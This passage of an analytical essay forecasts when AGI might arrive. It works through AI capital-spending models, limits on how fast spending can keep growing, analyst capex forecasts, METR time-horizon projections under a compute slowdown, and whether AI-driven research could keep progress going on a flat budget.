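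Wachter and Wachter try to infer those hopes from capital spending. In their model, companies add capital until the profit they expect from one more dollar of it just covers its cost. The capital they want is proportional to AI's productivity, so a sudden rise in investment implies that they believe AI has become more productive. The paper estimates that five companies will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify that spending.

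That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu considered each task that AI can take over and estimated that productivity would rise by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Companies are therefore investing as if AI will be far more useful than his estimate implies. They could be wrong, since the calculation depends entirely on the assumption that they invest rationally.

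The model can also be used to estimate how much hope alone might add to investment. Wachter and Wachter consider a two-year period in which another 2.7-fold jump has a 50% chance of arriving each year. If capital earns a third of the sector's income, a common assumption in economics, companies that believed in such a jump would want about 78% more capital than companies that ruled it out. They would want the extra capital before the jump happened, even if it never did.

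Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% figure to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and because it produces scenarios as varied as the industry's own forecasts. It does not measure what investors believe. Their figure for the years after 2030, only about 4% a year, has a firmer basis because they derive it from stock market valuations. Neither figure is a probability of AGI, because a jump in productivity need not involve a machine that can do everything a person can.

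Reverse causation is a particular problem for Davidson's method because he deliberately leaves out evidence about how advanced AI systems are. If spending grows because the systems are impressive, a forecaster who counts spending as effort indirectly includes some of that evidence. If the forecaster then raises the forecast again because recent models are impressive, or because investors are confident, they count part of that evidence twice.

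## What happens to the forecast when growth slows?

If effort triples every year until 2036, Davidson's method gives a 30% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036. If effort triples only in 2027 and 2028 and then levels off, the chance is about 15%, and the chance for the following decade drops to about 2.4%. Some slowdown is almost certain, because AI spending is already too large a share of the economy to triple many more times.

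### Why several-fold growth has to end

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion that year, about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. The table shows what would happen if that spending tripled every year while the economy stayed the same size.

| Year | AI capital spending | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
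| 2026 | $1 trillion | 3% | almost 1% |
| 2027 | $3 trillion | 9% | almost 3% |
| 2028 | $9 trillion | 27% | about 8% |
| 2029 | $27 trillion | 81% | about 25% |
| 2030 | $81 trillion | 243% | about 75% |
| 2031 | $243 trillion | 729% | over 200% |

Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling computing power annually would require spending to grow 2.3-fold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, spending would pass US GDP in 2031 instead of 2030, and world output in 2032 instead of 2031.

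The leading labs can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, for the two labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the world's AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

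Developers have also made training runs larger by running them for longer. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman estimated that without this lengthening, training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold. They doubted that runs would get much longer than a few months. A developer who starts later can train on better chips with better methods, and a company in a race wants to release its product. Sevilla and Edelman still expected a run of 10²⁹ calculations by 2030. That is 200 times the size of Grok 4's, and reaching it in five years would take growth of about 2.9-fold a year.

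Electricity and chip factories set limits too. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and the total then grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI alone would need nearly 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than a third of what the United States uses on average today. AI chip production has been easier to expand, because chipmakers can use production lines that used to make phone chips. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Patel estimated that AI used about 5% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. If he was right, AI chip production could grow 20-fold before it used all of that capacity, which would take a little over three years at 2.5-fold a year.

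#### Money may run short first

The big cloud companies are already spending nearly all the cash they generate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative in the latest quarter for all but Microsoft. They will have to borrow, sell shares or increase their revenue much faster to keep up this growth.

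Demand has been strong so far. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. But Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13%, after the company's total revenue and earnings missed forecasts.

OpenAI has less room to keep increasing its spending. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was also about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. If OpenAI tripled its compute spending again in 2027, it would need $150 billion, mostly from investors or lenders.

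### What analysts expect

Analysts expect the big cloud companies' capital spending to keep growing in 2027 and then level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts this spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion for each of the following three years. Annual growth would fall from 87% in 2026 to about 42% in 2027, and then to almost zero.

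The flat stretch from 2028 to 2030 is less reliable than the figure for 2027, because companies haven't announced budgets that far ahead and have recently spent more than they planned. In January 2026 the four companies that Fitzgerald follows planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by July the figure was at least $720 billion. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic than the consensus. It expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to increase their spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would be growth of 60%, down from 106% in 2026, and spending doesn't come close to tripling in either forecast.

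Expectations fell further in November 2026, after American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reports that the usually bullish analyst Dan Ives now expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Ives thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would never be built. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put around 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. An index of chip stocks fell as much as 11% that day, and the Nasdaq fell 2.4% in another sell-off on December 4.

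Share prices can fall without investment falling, and Ives still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But a company with a lower share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money, and the smaller data-center companies were already struggling to borrow after interest rates rose in the summer. The sell-off is better evidence about spending in 2028 and later, which companies have yet to finance, than about the data centers they are building now.

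### Soon or much later

If effort matters and its growth is about to slow, AGI is unusually likely to arrive in the next few years, and if it doesn't, it will probably arrive much later. Shulman made the first half of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In another version, money, power, chips and trained researchers all become hard to multiply between about 2028 and 2032, so by then AI must earn enough, or do enough of the research, to keep progress going.

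The illustration in which effort has tripled yearly since 2021 shows how sharp the drop could be. If all the effort up to the end of 2026 counts as 1, two more years of tripling bring the total to 9, with the field adding about 9.9 a year by then. If effort continues at that rate, the total reaches 88 at the end of 2036 and 187 at the end of 2046.

| Year | Total effort at the end of the year | Doublings during the year | Standard years | Chance of AGI that year |
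|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 1.58 | 26 | 4.1% |
| 2028 | 9 | 1.58 | 26 | 3.9% |
| 2029 | 19 | 1.07 | 18 | 2.6% |
| 2030 | 29 | 0.61 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 2036 | 88 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.4% |
| 2046 | 187 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.2% |

The ten years from 2027 to 2036 contain about 106 standard years instead of 261, which gives the 15% chance. About half of it falls in the first two years. The next decade contains only 18 standard years, and its 2.4% chance is close to the 2.6% a forecaster would get by counting calendar years.

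A decade worth 18 ordinary years has a slightly lower chance than one worth ten because a forecaster who counts effort has seen more failures. By the end of 2036, that forecaster has seen about 420 failed trials, while one who counts years has seen only 80. If effort went back to growing at the ordinary 4.3% a year after 2036, the first forecaster would expect to wait another 720 years for an even chance of AGI, and the second about 380. Nobody should take either number literally, but "much later" can mean centuries in this framework, and fast growth makes the outlook worse if it ends without producing AGI.

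The log-uniform prior gives higher probabilities but the same pattern. With 20 doublings left at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 79% if effort keeps tripling and 32% if it levels off after 2028. If AGI doesn't arrive in that decade, the chance for the following one is 8%.

#### Why the total keeps doubling

Cumulative effort keeps growing after yearly effort levels off. When effort has been tripling every year, most of the total is very recent, so one more year at the final level is enough to double it. The next doubling takes about two years, the one after that about four, and so on. Most of the benefit from the last period of rapid growth therefore comes within a few years of its end.

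The size of the largest training run, by contrast, does not accumulate from year to year. If a company trains on the same number of chips for the same time, the new run is no bigger, and under Davidson's compute measure the chance of AGI immediately drops to zero, even if the company still learns from repeated runs. The company could delay the end of growth in run size by a year or two by using more of its chips for one run.

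#### Flat spending is not flat computing

The drop to 2.4% requires effort itself to stop growing. If effort means computation, it would keep growing even if spending stayed level, because each year's money would buy about 30% more computation than the last. Chips also last several years, so companies would be adding to their stock as well as replacing it. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029 for these reasons.

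If effort grows by 30% a year after 2028 instead of staying flat, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 rises from 15% to 18%. The chance for the following decade rises more, from 2.4% to about 8%. So "soon or much later" is too stark a forecast if chips keep improving. The chance per year still falls a lot, but AGI in the 2040s would not be much more surprising than AGI in the 2030s.

Davidson treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research. At that rate, the 30% forecast is only about 10% even before growth slows, and leveling off after 2028 lowers it to about 4%.

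### A slowdown on METR's scale

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied a slowdown to something easier to check than AGI, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, this time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve when companies put more compute into experiments, although each improvement is harder to find than the last, much as in the model that Bloom and colleagues use. If experiments and training keep constant shares of research compute, it follows that

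growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

*c* is constant only if each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, accounting for 91% of the variation within each family and test, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had trained the models. The gains leveled off slightly for the largest models.

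They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. On the simple trend, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029, but the slowdown would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI makes a smaller share of the progress they require before growth slows.

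The delays could be longer if returns to compute diminish, as may be happening with the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Growth in staff makes little difference. If OpenAI's workforce kept growing 1.6-fold a year while growth in compute halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

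This supports the "soon or much later" argument with a measured trend instead of a prior, but the evidence is narrow because it extrapolates one company's history and the behavior of two model families over several more years. The time horizon has also grown faster since the paper came out, while the growth of training compute has not clearly changed, so a strict proportion between the two now looks doubtful. OpenAI made its projection before its revenue fell short, and the shortfall could bring the slowdown forward.

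### How many abilities are missing?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept that computation drives AI progress but still expect a long wait for AGI. Both worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu said that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years. He said that AI had gained perhaps three major abilities in that time (playing complex games, using language, and reasoning in areas such as mathematics and programming), or about one for every three orders of magnitude.

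He thought that three or four orders of magnitude were left before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable fraction of world output. At that rate, the rest of the scale-up would deliver one more major ability. The abilities he thought might be missing included staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does. If AGI needs more than one of these, developers will have to find the others after growth slows. If spending stays flat and chips improve by 30% a year, another three orders of magnitude would take about 26 years. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this a few years sooner.

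Patel objected that the latest abilities had taken little extra computation. He estimated that teaching models to reason took only about 1% more, so autonomy might be just as easy to add. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because developers had already built huge models to add it to, and that in 2015 it would have seemed insurmountable. That is a fair answer, but it also weakens the count, because if an ability can appear suddenly once enough groundwork exists, three past examples are little help in estimating how much more groundwork the next one needs.

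Later evidence on the count is also mixed. By late 2026, teams of agents were working for days or weeks on a single mathematical proof. At its usual rate, training compute would have grown by only about one order of magnitude since the interview, so AI has become more coherent over long tasks sooner than the count implies. But a proof is an unusually well-defined task. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if AI could download an unfamiliar video game, released after its training ended, and play it through, or if OpenAI's yearly revenue reached something like $500 billion, which is about ten times its current revenue.

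### Can AI research replace spending?

Growth could also avoid the slowdown if AI did the research. Shulman told Patel that software progress was doubling the effective power of AI developers' chips about every eight months, and that AI's own contribution could cut the doubling time to four months, then two, then one. A company can run better software on all its existing chips immediately, while a new chip design takes months to produce. Effective effort could therefore keep growing on a fixed budget.

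Shulman estimates that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% to 35% more research than the one before. If it takes 30% more, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do, then each doubling takes only 65% as long as the last. If the first takes eight months, the next two take 5.2 and 3.4 months, and in theory an infinite series of doublings would take less than two years. Shulman expects the process to slow down as software approaches the limit of what the hardware can do, but only after AI has far surpassed people.

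In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Research depends on compute for experiments, so adding AI researchers without adding chips doesn't speed up a company's progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins.

Most people would put the truth between these two assumptions. By Shulman's figures, if doubling research labor on the same chips raises the pace of research by more than about 30%, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last and progress speeds up without new money. If it raises the pace by less, each doubling takes longer and progress slows, though more gently than spending alone would suggest. Evidence from Anthropic and Google in late 2026 conflicts on how much AI labor adds, and both companies were still adding chips quickly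 at the time. Nobody has yet seen a leading lab try to keep up its pace on a flat budget.
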